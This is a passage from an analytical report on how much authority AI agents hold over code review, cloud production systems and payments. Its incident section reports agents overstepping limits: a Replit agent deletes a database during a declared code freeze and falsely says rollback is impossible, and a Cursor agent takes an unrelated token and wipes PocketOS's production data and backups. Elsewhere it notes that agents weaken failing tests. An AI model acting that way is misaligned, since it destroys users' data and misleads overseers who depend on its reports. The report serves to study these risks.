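The other 56% may still have been read. Claude Code usually works through the developer's own account, so the developer counts as the author, and Amplifying records no human reviewer even if she reads every line before merging. A developer who maintains a project alone has no colleague to ask for a review. The 44% therefore measures how often a second person took part, and it can overstate scrutiny as well as understate it. Chung and Hassan (2026) point out in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that a thirty-second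 "looks good to me" leaves the same entry in the log as a careful review.

Amplifying's *Autonomy* reports that the share of pull requests with a second reviewer was 79.5% for Copilot, 70.7% for Cursor, 44.4% for Claude Code, and 32% for both Codex and Devin, based on at most 120 pull requests per product. Some of this variation arises because, when an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the developer who asked for the change is not the author, so her review counts as a second person's. But that can't explain Devin's low share, since Devin also has its own account.

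Older data show that human review differed widely depending on whether a bot account or a person opened the pull request. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from 2025 in the same set of popular repositories. Among merged pull requests that bot accounts opened, under 2% had received no comment or review from a person. Among merged ones that people opened with an agent's help, 79% had received none from anyone but the author and AI bots. The figure was 19.8% for merged pull requests without a known agent.

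The gap between 79% and 19.8% is troubling even if every developer read the agent's code carefully, because only one person understands a change that nobody else reviews. Under the older practice, one person wrote a change and another checked it, so at least two people understood it. Gao and colleagues suspect that the agent-assisted changes were mostly easy ones, which would make a light review sensible, but they did not test this. Contributors with no earlier code in the project received the least scrutiny, whereas in ordinary human work newcomers received the most reviews. Of these contributors' 13,618 merged agent-assisted pull requests, 11,817 had no outside feedback, and the average one was merged in about four hours.

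A recorded review may also come from another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 71% of agents' pull requests received some review, but only agents reviewed 58% of those, so about 30% of all agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. Instructions to an agent made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests. Agents also repair one another's work. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, an audit of the review agent CodeRabbit found 81 automatic fixes to changes that credited another agent, and projects merged 57 of them.

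Projects seem to be getting more careful. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review fell steadily. The repositories that did skip reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers focus on the changes they consider riskiest. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because projects use tests to check later changes automatically. An agent that can't get its code to pass may weaken the test instead. In Zarzycki's census, 4.9% of the instruction files with rules on test writing forbid this, so some maintainers have evidently encountered the problem.

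In 2025, people carried out nearly all merges of agent-related pull requests. Chung and Hassan traced 29,585 such pull requests, mostly from April to September. Bots merged 54 of them, or 0.24% of all the merges. A person had reviewed 33 of those 54 first. The other 21 had no recorded review, and Chung and Hassan treat them as the upper limit for merges that an agent decided on its own. That limit holds only for bot accounts, because an agent that merged through a developer's credentials would have been counted as the developer. Even when a person did merge a change, the log doesn't show whether they had read it.

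Projects merge 91.1% of Claude Code's recent pull requests, 84.7% of Codex's and 67.6% of Copilot's, according to Amplifying. These figures include pull requests that developers opened and merged themselves, so a high merge rate is not evidence that a second person approved the changes.

### Private code and the decision to release

Most commercial software sits in private repositories, so the evidence about it consists mainly of what companies choose to report. The highest figures come from Anthropic. The company reported in its October 2026 securities filing, as summarized by Amplifying, that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In June, it had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The two figures may count different things, since The Decoder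 reported in June that Anthropic's leaders already put the share above 90% if they included scripts and experiments.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from impressive numbers, although a securities filing exposes it to legal penalties if they mislead investors. The larger problem is that the numbers measure who wrote the code, and there is much less information about who approves it. WinBuzzer reported that Anthropic's engineers choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge. Claude also checks every proposed change before anyone can merge it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a retrospective test, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

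The pace of work leaves limited time for human review. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted in January that he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). In a ten-hour day, 27 pull requests leave about 22 minutes each, including the time to explain the task. That is enough time to read a small change carefully but probably not a large one, and Cherny didn't say in his post how large the pull requests were.

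For large companies outside the AI laboratories, the closest figures concern code they publish. Robbes and colleagues found agent files, or mentions of them, in 63% of the 52 new public repositories that Microsoft contributed to their sample, compared with 31% of its 934 older ones. For Amazon, the shares were 75% of 24 and 17% of 415. Google had only nine new repositories in the sample, and four had them. These counts show that agents work on some of these companies' projects, but not how much of the code they write or what review rules apply. A company may well treat a public example project more casually than its payment system.

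According to a report that Robbes and colleagues cite, CodeCompose, an older coding tool at Meta, wrote 8% of the company's code, and programmers accepted 22% of its suggestions. CodeCompose completed code as people typed, so programmers accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. An agent may deliver a whole feature for a programmer to accept or reject at once, in which case the same share of a company's code involves far fewer human decisions.

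The share of code that an agent writes is therefore a poor measure of its authority. If Claude writes all of a firm's code but an engineer approves every merge, Claude can only propose changes. It has much less authority than an agent that writes 2% of the code but can push it to a server that customers use. Some vendors still leave this last step to people. Cursor's Rollouts feature, from September 2026, monitors new releases and can propose undoing a bad one, but it doesn't merge or roll back anything automatically, according to Amplifying.

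To count the firms that have dropped that step, researchers would need the repositories' protection rules and the settings of the programs that deploy the code. Chung and Hassan tried to check the protection rules of the public repositories they studied, but found that GitHub shows them only to people with administrative access.

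## Agents with access to cloud systems and production databases

After an online shop releases its code, somebody has to keep it running on servers, which the shop usually rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Settings determine how many servers there are, which ones can connect to each other and who can reach them from outside. A database stores customer records and orders, and backups hold earlier copies of it. Engineers call this live system production. Most teams also keep a separate copy for testing, called staging, where they can break things without affecting customers.

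An agent can usually do more damage with a credential for production than with one for a code repository. If an agent merges bad code, the repository still has every earlier version. A command to a cloud provider takes effect at once, and a database has no history except its backups. If an online shop's last backup ran at midnight and an agent deletes the database at six in the evening, the shop loses that day's orders even if the restore succeeds. The same credential may also let the agent delete the backups. At a firm that deploys every merge automatically, an agent that can merge code can also change production.

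### AWS's operations agent

Both large cloud providers now sell agents for this work. AWS DevOps Agent, which AWS recently renamed AWS Ops Agent, starts an investigation when an alarm goes off. It reads logs, settings and recent code changes, looks for the cause and suggests a fix. At first it was only supposed to read, and in December 2025 AWS advised customers not to give it permission to modify or delete resources.

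On 25 August 2026, AWS's *What's new* (2026) announced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but the customer must enable actions that create or modify something.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, went through the process on a demonstration system. The customer first registers a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS offers a ready-made policy for this role that allows almost every action on every resource, except in services that manage identities, accounts and credentials. The customer then switches on agent actions in the settings.

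The agent proposes an operation and waits for an operator to press "Approve". It then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources involved. The credentials can include only operations on a list that AWS maintains. Even if the role allows it and the operator approves, the agent won't delete resources, change the permission boundaries that constrain it, or pass a role to another service, which could indirectly widen its access.

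In Takayama's first test, a missing firewall rule had cut off a database. The agent found the problem but couldn't restore the rule because that operation was not on AWS's list. In the second test, a network route was wrong. Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

AWS calls the role a ceiling and "not a standing grant", which is fair in that the agent needs a new approval for each change. But the role stays in the customer's account between tasks, and AWS's software narrows the permissions each time. A customer who uses the ready-made policy therefore depends on that software working correctly. Customers can reduce this dependence by writing a narrower policy, because an operation outside the role fails even after approval.

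The arrangement does keep a clear record. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, links every approval and action to the operator who approved it.

The agent's reach has grown quickly since August. According to AWS's *Document history* (2026), customers have been able to connect all of an organization's accounts to it since 19 November, and on 20 November AWS documented more actions in outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty. Since 2 December, the agent has been able to carry out a repair plan one stage at a time, and the operator can stop the plan or roll back its changes. AWS still requires approval, promising on its current product page that "nothing runs until you approve".

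### Microsoft's operations agent

Azure SRE Agent does similar work for Microsoft's customers. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent gets its own Azure identity, a kind of service account. The customer chooses which groups of resources the agent covers and sets its permission level to Reader or Privileged. A Reader agent can mostly only view resources, although Microsoft's default setup also lets it close alerts. A Privileged agent can make changes to the types of resources it finds in those groups. An agent with no assigned groups has no permissions.

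When Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission it needs, it can ask to use an administrator's permissions for one operation, after which it returns to its own identity. Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can grant their permissions or approve actions. According to Microsoft, the "Approve action" button means that the agent already has sufficient permissions, while "Grant permissions" means that Azure has denied the agent access and it needs the administrator's permissions.

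The agent's run mode determines whether it waits for approval. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft's documentation describes Review as the default, but as of June 2026 it was only a fallback, because incident response plans and scheduled tasks had their own setting, which defaulted to Autonomous. In the same documentation, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it act alone.

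A customer could choose the Privileged level, write an incident plan, leave the default in place and end up with an agent that changes live systems without asking for approval. In Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, and the agent can send emails or post to Teams without approval unless the customer adds further controls.

Azure's agent also has fewer built-in limits than AWS's. Microsoft says it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its identity has permission for, including the command for assigning roles, which gives access to others. Customers can revoke all the agent's permissions in a resource group by removing the group from its scope. Microsoft has since extended the agent to AWS and Google Cloud, and its Google Cloud connections start with read access.

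### Who uses them, and for what

Microsoft reports the most extensive use, which is within its own operations. When it released the agent for general use in March 2026, it reported that more than 1,300 agents were working on its services and had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. By August, according to Microsoft (2026), the agent covered over 3,000 of the company's services and had handled more than 1.5 million incidents, resolving "up to 50%" of them without human involvement.

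That would be as many as 750,000 incidents without a person involved, but the phrase "up to" may refer to the best-performing services. An incident can also end without a change to a system, for example if the agent recognizes a false alarm. The March figure counts incidents mitigated and the August figure counts incidents processed, so they don't show how fast autonomous repair has grown.

The customer statements that AWS publishes mostly describe using the agent to investigate problems. The Brazilian bank Banco Bmg has it investigate more than 350 production incidents a day. The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs uses it to trace connection faults across more than 130 AWS accounts. Nubank, a digital bank with over 140 million customers, shut down more than 900 servers in a disaster exercise in Mexico. In Nubank's tests, a different AWS tool injects the faults, and the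 agent collects the evidence and writes the reports.

Amazon's own advertising division has begun experimenting with passing the agent's findings to other agents, which would "propose and ship fixes autonomously".

AWS chose these statements to sell the product, so their claimed time savings deserve some skepticism. They are better evidence that the agent made few changes to production systems, since AWS would have good reason to advertise a bank that let the agent repair them. Some of the statements may date from before August 2026, when the agent could not yet make such changes.

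### Replit, July 2025

These limits apply only to these products. A coding agent that obtains a cloud credential, or works on a platform that connects it directly to live data, may face no similar limits.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from a user's instructions. According to an article excerpted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app, its database and the agent were all on Replit, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. The access the agent used to develop the app extended to the live database, so it didn't have to find a password. The agent deleted the whole database, which contained executives' contact details.

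Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, with no technical lock to enforce it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he could not roll the database back. This was wrong. In posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", and The Stack (2025) pointed out that rollbacks include database changes, according to Replit's documentation. Reports differ on whether Lemkin or Replit recovered the data, but agree that it was recovered. If Lemkin had believed the false statement and given up, it could have done more harm than the deletion.

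Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Over the following weekend, Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. Masad also announced better rollbacks and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause, according to NDTV (2025).

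### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

The second incident happened inside Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting on it. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025 that involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The newspaper reported that Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026). TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the sources as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

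Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The credential was a misconfigured role, but Amazon hasn't explained which permissions the role included or which it should have left out. By its account, the damage was limited to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

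The missing safeguard was a second person's approval, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon told CRN that Kiro requests authorization before acting and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. But an authorization request helps little if the engineer approves it without thinking or has told the agent to proceed without asking.

The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. In its published reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it didn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. A role with excessive permissions and an agent that used them badly could both have contributed. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, so outsiders can't check what the agent did or how AWS restored the service.

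### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small company, suffered the most serious damage of the three. It makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April.

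According to a summary of Crane's account on Bubbles, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete any volume, including those in production.

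Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the token was not restricted to staging. The command deleted the production database in nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same command deleted them too.

PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy of its data, according to Particle News' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Reservations and new customer sign-ups were missing just as rental firms needed them for the weekend. Railway later restored the lost data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. It also changed its system so that deletions no longer take effect immediately, according to Particle News' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

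Most of these details come from Crane, who had reason to be angry with both Cursor and Railway. The recovery and the new delay are consistent with his account, since Railway probably would not have added a delay if deletions had already required confirmation.

### Was it the agent or the access?

Amazon makes the strongest argument for blaming access settings. It points out that a misconfigured role is dangerous with any tool, and that a person or an ordinary script could have caused the same disruption. The argument also applies to the other two incidents. If Replit had separated its databases, or if Railway had limited the token to web domains, the agent could have made the same mistake and done little or no damage.

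The damage required both the access and the agent's behavior. A script for managing domains would not have searched through unrelated files for a more useful token. Most engineers who hit a credential error in staging would probably have asked a colleague before deleting anything. A human contractor would have understood that the freeze Lemkin declared covered the database. Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

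Accounts of the PocketOS incident differ on whether anyone gave the agent access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to let an agent into production. In Crane's account, the agent was working in staging and found the token by itself. Both accounts are partly true. Nobody assigned the agent to production, but an agent that can read a developer's files can use any credential stored in them.

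Crane also published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted this way. The model wrote it afterwards, in response to a question, and a language model can produce a plausible account of its behavior whether or not the account is accurate. The rules are more informative, because they show that PocketOS, like Lemkin, had relied on written instructions where it needed a technical barrier.

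Access settings limit how much an agent can destroy, and the agent's behavior affects how often it tries. The fixes that Replit, Amazon and Railway announced mostly concerned access and recovery, but that doesn't prove access was the main cause. Restricting access is the sensible fix even when the agent's behavior is largely the cause, because a company can separate two databases within days but can't guarantee that a model will obey an instruction.

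### How companies issue and withdraw credentials

PocketOS had a token with excessive permissions in a forgotten file, and surveys suggest that many organizations manage agents' credentials loosely. The most detailed survey from 2026 is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. The alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Aembit, a vendor, commissioned the survey.

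In a survey of organizations, 67% used agents to automate tasks and half used them to write code. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that only 15% had no agents in production environments. More than half gave agents identities meant for software, but 43% relied on shared accounts, which make it hard to tell who did what or to remove only the agent's access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations in the same survey couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

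In February, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey of about 285 respondents, paid for by Strata Identity, which sells identity management software. It found that 84% of organizations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behavior or access. Only 21% kept an up-to-date register of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments, according to Business Wire. Without a register, an administrator who wants to withdraw an agent's access must first find out where the agent has access.

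The best figures on withdrawing access are slightly older and come from a survey of 383 professionals that Oasis Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, conducted in August and September 2025. BriefGlance's *AI Identity Security Lags, Exposing Enterprises to Growing Risk* reports that 78% of organizations had no documented policy for creating and removing AI identities, and only 14% had fully automated the process. At 24% of organizations, replacing a credential took more than a day. An attacker could therefore have more than a day to use a leaked credential, while PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

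All three sponsors have a commercial interest in the results, because alarming figures help sell security products. The samples are also small. Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be more than six percentage points. People who answer surveys about agent security may also be unusually worried about it. The figures on confidence are the least useful, since a security manager who doubts she would pass an audit may simply be cautious. Answers about whether a company has a register or a written policy are more reliable, because they concern matters of fact.

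### Why incidents give no failure rate

Three well-known incidents in ten months, and destruction that took nine seconds, are not enough to show that such failures are either rare or inevitable. To calculate a failure rate, a researcher would need to know how many times agents have worked on live systems and how many times they have damaged them, and neither number is available.

The public learned of the Replit and PocketOS incidents because two founders wrote about them online, and of the Kiro incident because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that restores its database before customers notice has little reason to announce the incident. Incident databases also miss unreported cases. The AI Incident Database's entry on Kiro draws on press articles, a blog post and Amazon's reply, so it can include only what somebody has already made public. Some companies may not know about their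 own cases, because many can't distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an agent failure. The Kiro incident is an agent failure if the Financial Times' sources are right and a user error if Amazon is right. There are so few public cases that reclassifying one changes the total by a third.

Microsoft's published totals could hide damaging actions by its agent. If the agent resolved 750,000 incidents without a person, as the company reports, but made things worse one time in 10,000, it would have taken 75 damaging actions inside a single company without changing those totals.

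## Agents that make payments

PocketOS lost its database because a token meant for web domains could also delete storage. Payment companies have tried to avoid that kind of overbroad access by giving agents credentials that cover only one purchase, or purchases within stated limits. A wrong payment can be harder to undo than a wrong change to a server, because a company can restore a database from its own backup but usually needs the seller or a bank to return its money.

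### Paying without a card number

An agent that knows a card number can try to spend up to the card's limit at any shop that accepts it. A safer option is a token, a substitute number that the card network can match to the real card. The network can restrict the token's use and cancel it without replacing the card. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenized versions of consumers' chosen cards, which would keep those accounts' rewards and controls. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay service lets agents pay retailers and some government charges, such as parking tickets.

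An agent can also pay through an account the user already has. If she has saved a card with an online grocer and connects that account to the agent, the agent can place an order without seeing the card number. The grocer may not be able to tell that an agent placed it.

Developers whose agents buy data or computing power often give them a wallet of stablecoins, which are digital money pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The agent can spend only the wallet's balance.

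### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

Suppose a man asks his shopping agent for a pair of sneakers and has his phone ready to approve the purchase. According to AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, he may already have connected the agent to a credential provider, such as his digital wallet. The agent interacts with one or more merchants and assembles a cart. The merchant then signs the cart, and PayPal describes this signature as the merchant's guarantee that it will fulfill the order.

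In AP2, the agent next prepares two linked documents, a Checkout Mandate that covers what he is buying and a Payment Mandate that covers how he pays for it. The agent can't approve them on his behalf. According to the vendor Eco's explanation of AP2 version 0.2, the agent passes them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no agent controls, which shows him the purchase and collects his signature. Without this separation, a faulty or hijacked agent could show him one price and submit another.

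The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to the credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network. If they accept it, the agent receives a payment credential and gives it to the merchant along with the Checkout Mandate. The merchant confirms that the checkout matches the one it created and asks its payment processor to collect the money. Receipts for the checkout and the payment complete the record.

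### Setting the limits in advance

A user can limit what an agent spends by signing for an exact price. The user can also sign before the product is on sale. The payment processor Worldline gives the example of a consumer who wants limited-edition sneakers "the moment they are released next Tuesday", as long as they cost less than €250. The consumer signs once, and the agent completes the purchase alone.

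*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes how an agent can make a purchase after the user has left. The user first signs "open" mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. Once the agent has a checkout, it selects the open mandates that cover it, then writes "closed" mandates for the actual purchase and signs them with its own key. It presents the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider and the corresponding Checkout Mandates to the merchant, so both can compare the purchase with the limits. Older descriptions of AP2 call the mandate containing the limits an Intent Mandate and the one containing the exact basket a Cart Mandate.

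When a person approves each purchase, the agent has write access with approval. A mandate given in advance lets the agent make purchases without further approval, and only this arrangement can give it standing access to money. The extent of that access depends on the mandate's terms. A mandate for one pair of sneakers next Tuesday gives the agent barely any standing access, while a mandate to spend up to €200 a month on household supplies would be much closer to the purchasing card that a company gives an employee.

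The credential provider and the merchant can check only the limits that the user wrote down. They can reject sneakers at €270, but if the mandate doesn't mention a size, a pair that doesn't fit will pass. Approving the purchase when it happens gives the user a chance to notice the size. She is less likely to notice it if she approves many purchases a day; the testers in Anthropic's experiment became worse at catching dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated.

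Mandates also have explicit expiry times, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026). Stopping one early is harder because the agent already has the signed document, so deleting the user's copy doesn't cancel it. Someone who checks the mandate has to know to refuse it. The credential provider is well placed to do this, since the agent can't pay until the provider releases a payment credential. The user's bank can also block the card, but that stops the user's other payments with it too. The owner of a prepaid wallet can stop adding money and, if the wallet allows it, withdraw the balance.

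Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues that consumers must gain confidence through use before they let agents pay for them, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). If shoppers behave like Claude Code's users, they will approve fewer purchases individually as they gain experience.

### What shopping agents are known to have bought

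OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails or make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts and services the user has connected. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

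Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them use Muse, have connected a way to pay, or have let it buy something.

Purchase volumes for both agents appear to be undisclosed. Forlini gives no figure for Dots, although the $100 subscribers had been using them for two months. OpenAI includes ordering groceries in LifeVal, its evaluation of how well agents handle everyday tasks, but the results don't show how many purchases users make.

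Some people may have given an agent the ability to buy things without meaning to. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Muse and Dots can access emails, logins and calendar events. Someone might share a shop login so that the agent can track a parcel. If the shop has their card on file, the agent may be able to place an order with the same login, unless the shop or the agent's maker requires a further step.

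OpenAI had already tried to bring shopping into ChatGPT with Instant Checkout, which used the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts that a year earlier he and other industry leaders had expected MCP and ACP to be the foundation of shopping by agents. He now considers that view outdated because personal agents such as Muse and Dots have attracted consumers faster. His remark suggests that Instant Checkout did not become the industry's model, but it included no figures on how much people bought through the feature.

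Lambert also called the present moment "a bit of a turning point", but he described wide adoption as still to come: "we're rapidly getting to something that will see real adoption". Roberts gives no transaction volumes for Agent Pay. His example of its use is a promotional video in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign.

PYMNTS's highlights from Mastercard's third-quarter results include 10% growth in US credit volume and an 81% contactless share of in-person purchases, but no figure for agents. Mastercard issues tokens for agents, so it should be able to count their purchases. The numbers may be too small to advertise, or Mastercard may prefer to keep them private.

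### Counting payments on a blockchain

Much better data exist for x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, because its payments take place on public blockchains. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a "Payment Required" message and a price. The agent signs an authorization, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

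These wallets give agents standing access to money. A developer deposits an allowance, and the agent spends it "without asking a person to approve each purchase" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Grigera Naón reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for Base, the blockchain on which most x402 payments are made. By the third quarter of 2026, the running total had passed 138 million payments, compared with only about 1,500 in the middle of 2025. Over 87% were for less than ten cents, and agents typically bought computing power, live web data and code tools.

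By August 2026, agents had spent only slightly more than $50 million through x402, an average of about 30 cents per payment, according to 葉 (2026), *AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣 交易責任歸屬難題浮現*. Most payments were under ten cents, so a small number of larger ones must account for most of the total. 葉 also cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that agents will handle 15 to 25% of US e-commerce by 2030. Americans already spend more than $1 trillion a year online, so even 15% would be over $150 billion a year.

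Much of the $50 million may not be real commerce either. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136,708,672 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. It checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. In 21.2% of the payments it did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% were between wallets that appeared linked, for example because the same source had funded them. The remaining 15%, about 20.5 million payments, went to apparently separate recipients.

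At most $20.3 million in payments was not provably manufactured. Only $187,861, about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. The true amount of independent trade lies between those two figures, a range too wide to support any confident claim about how much agents buy.

Because facilitators cover the fees, someone can inflate the payment count almost for free by sending money back and forth between their own wallets. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, and they link the inflated count to rewards for activity. But a company that runs wallets for its customers would also produce payments between linked wallets, and that could be a legitimate business. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) notes that the classifications don't establish intent.

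Chainalysis has other evidence that developers are using agents for regular work. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. An operator cycling its own money through new wallets could produce both patterns, so neither answers the objection. Ling and colleagues also found that the number of payers was shrinking while each made more payments. The Chainalysis total for the third quarter is barely higher than Ling and colleagues' total for June, so either growth nearly stopped over the summer or the two teams count differently.

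### Payment tools and the UK's financial authorities

Regulators can also look at which payment tools developers publish. In Stein's data, the number of public MCP servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and their downloads also grew. Many of the new tools handle cryptocurrency.

The number of public agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so the 34-fold increase in payment servers gives no sign that payments were growing faster than the rest. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. The 1,578 payment servers were about 8% of the collection. A language model classified the servers, and human reviewers agreed with it 83% of the time. Most importantly, the count includes any server that can send money, whether or not it has ever done so.

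Stein developed the monitoring in a trial with UK financial authorities, and the AI Security Institute is collaborating with the Bank of England. He says regulators are concerned that agents could enable more cryptocurrency transactions, with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse them. If the monitoring showed a rise in a certain kind of tool, that could help the authorities decide which companies to interview and what usage data to request. Stein reports no rule or investigation resulting from the trial. He suggests that future monitoring should measure agents' share of all transactions, which would require data from payment systems as well as counts of published software.

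### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Existing consumer law on the use of someone else's card was written for people, and how far it applies to software is unsettled. Under US Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave her card or code to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap doesn't cover purchases by someone acting with her authority. If banks treat an agent like a person who borrowed the card, the user who connected it will often pay for its mistakes. She would also need to notify the bank when she disconnects the agent.

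AP2's documentation also raises the question of who is accountable for an incorrect purchase. The protocol supplies evidence to whoever decides the dispute. That could be a card network, a wallet operator or a government agency, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a summary of the specification. Liability is meant to fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on an AI agent only if a "load-bearing decision" by the agent was wrong. An agent has no money of its own, so the company that provides it would presumably be liable in that case. The specification distinguishes wrong items that the user approved from those she didn't, but its table of such cases is only illustrative.

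The sneaker purchase shows how the evidence might be used in a dispute. If the user approved a screen with the wrong size on it, his signature would count against him, and he would depend on the shop's returns policy. If the agent paid €270 under a mandate for €250, the mandates would show that someone failed to enforce the limit. The hardest case is when the sneakers meet every written condition but are plainly not what the user wanted. The merchant would have a valid mandate, and the user would have to argue that the agent misunderstood him.

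A buyer who pays on a blockchain has less chance of a refund. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) points out that a settled payment stays in place even if the agent later corrects its answer. An agent can also value a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing, so a user who checks only the answer won't notice the waste. According to 葉, Mastercard argues that cards are better for large purchases that may need credit or a way to resolve disputes. Mastercard has an interest in saying so, but the advantage is real, because a card network can return a buyer's money without the seller's cooperation.

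Sellers of agent wallets mostly try to limit how much money an agent can lose. In August, Cloudflare introduced wallets that let a company set spending limits and approved merchants for each agent, and AWS has added budget and time controls. An agent with $50 in its wallet can't lose more than $50, but if the company refills the wallet automatically, the possible loss depends on how often it is refilled.

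葉 writes that liability for an agent's bad purchase on a blockchain is unresolved, and that the lack of legal frameworks, insurance and accountability standards hinders wider use. The article cites no disputed purchases. If disputes prove rare, that would be weak evidence that agents buy well, because few people would file a claim over ten cents' worth of useless data.

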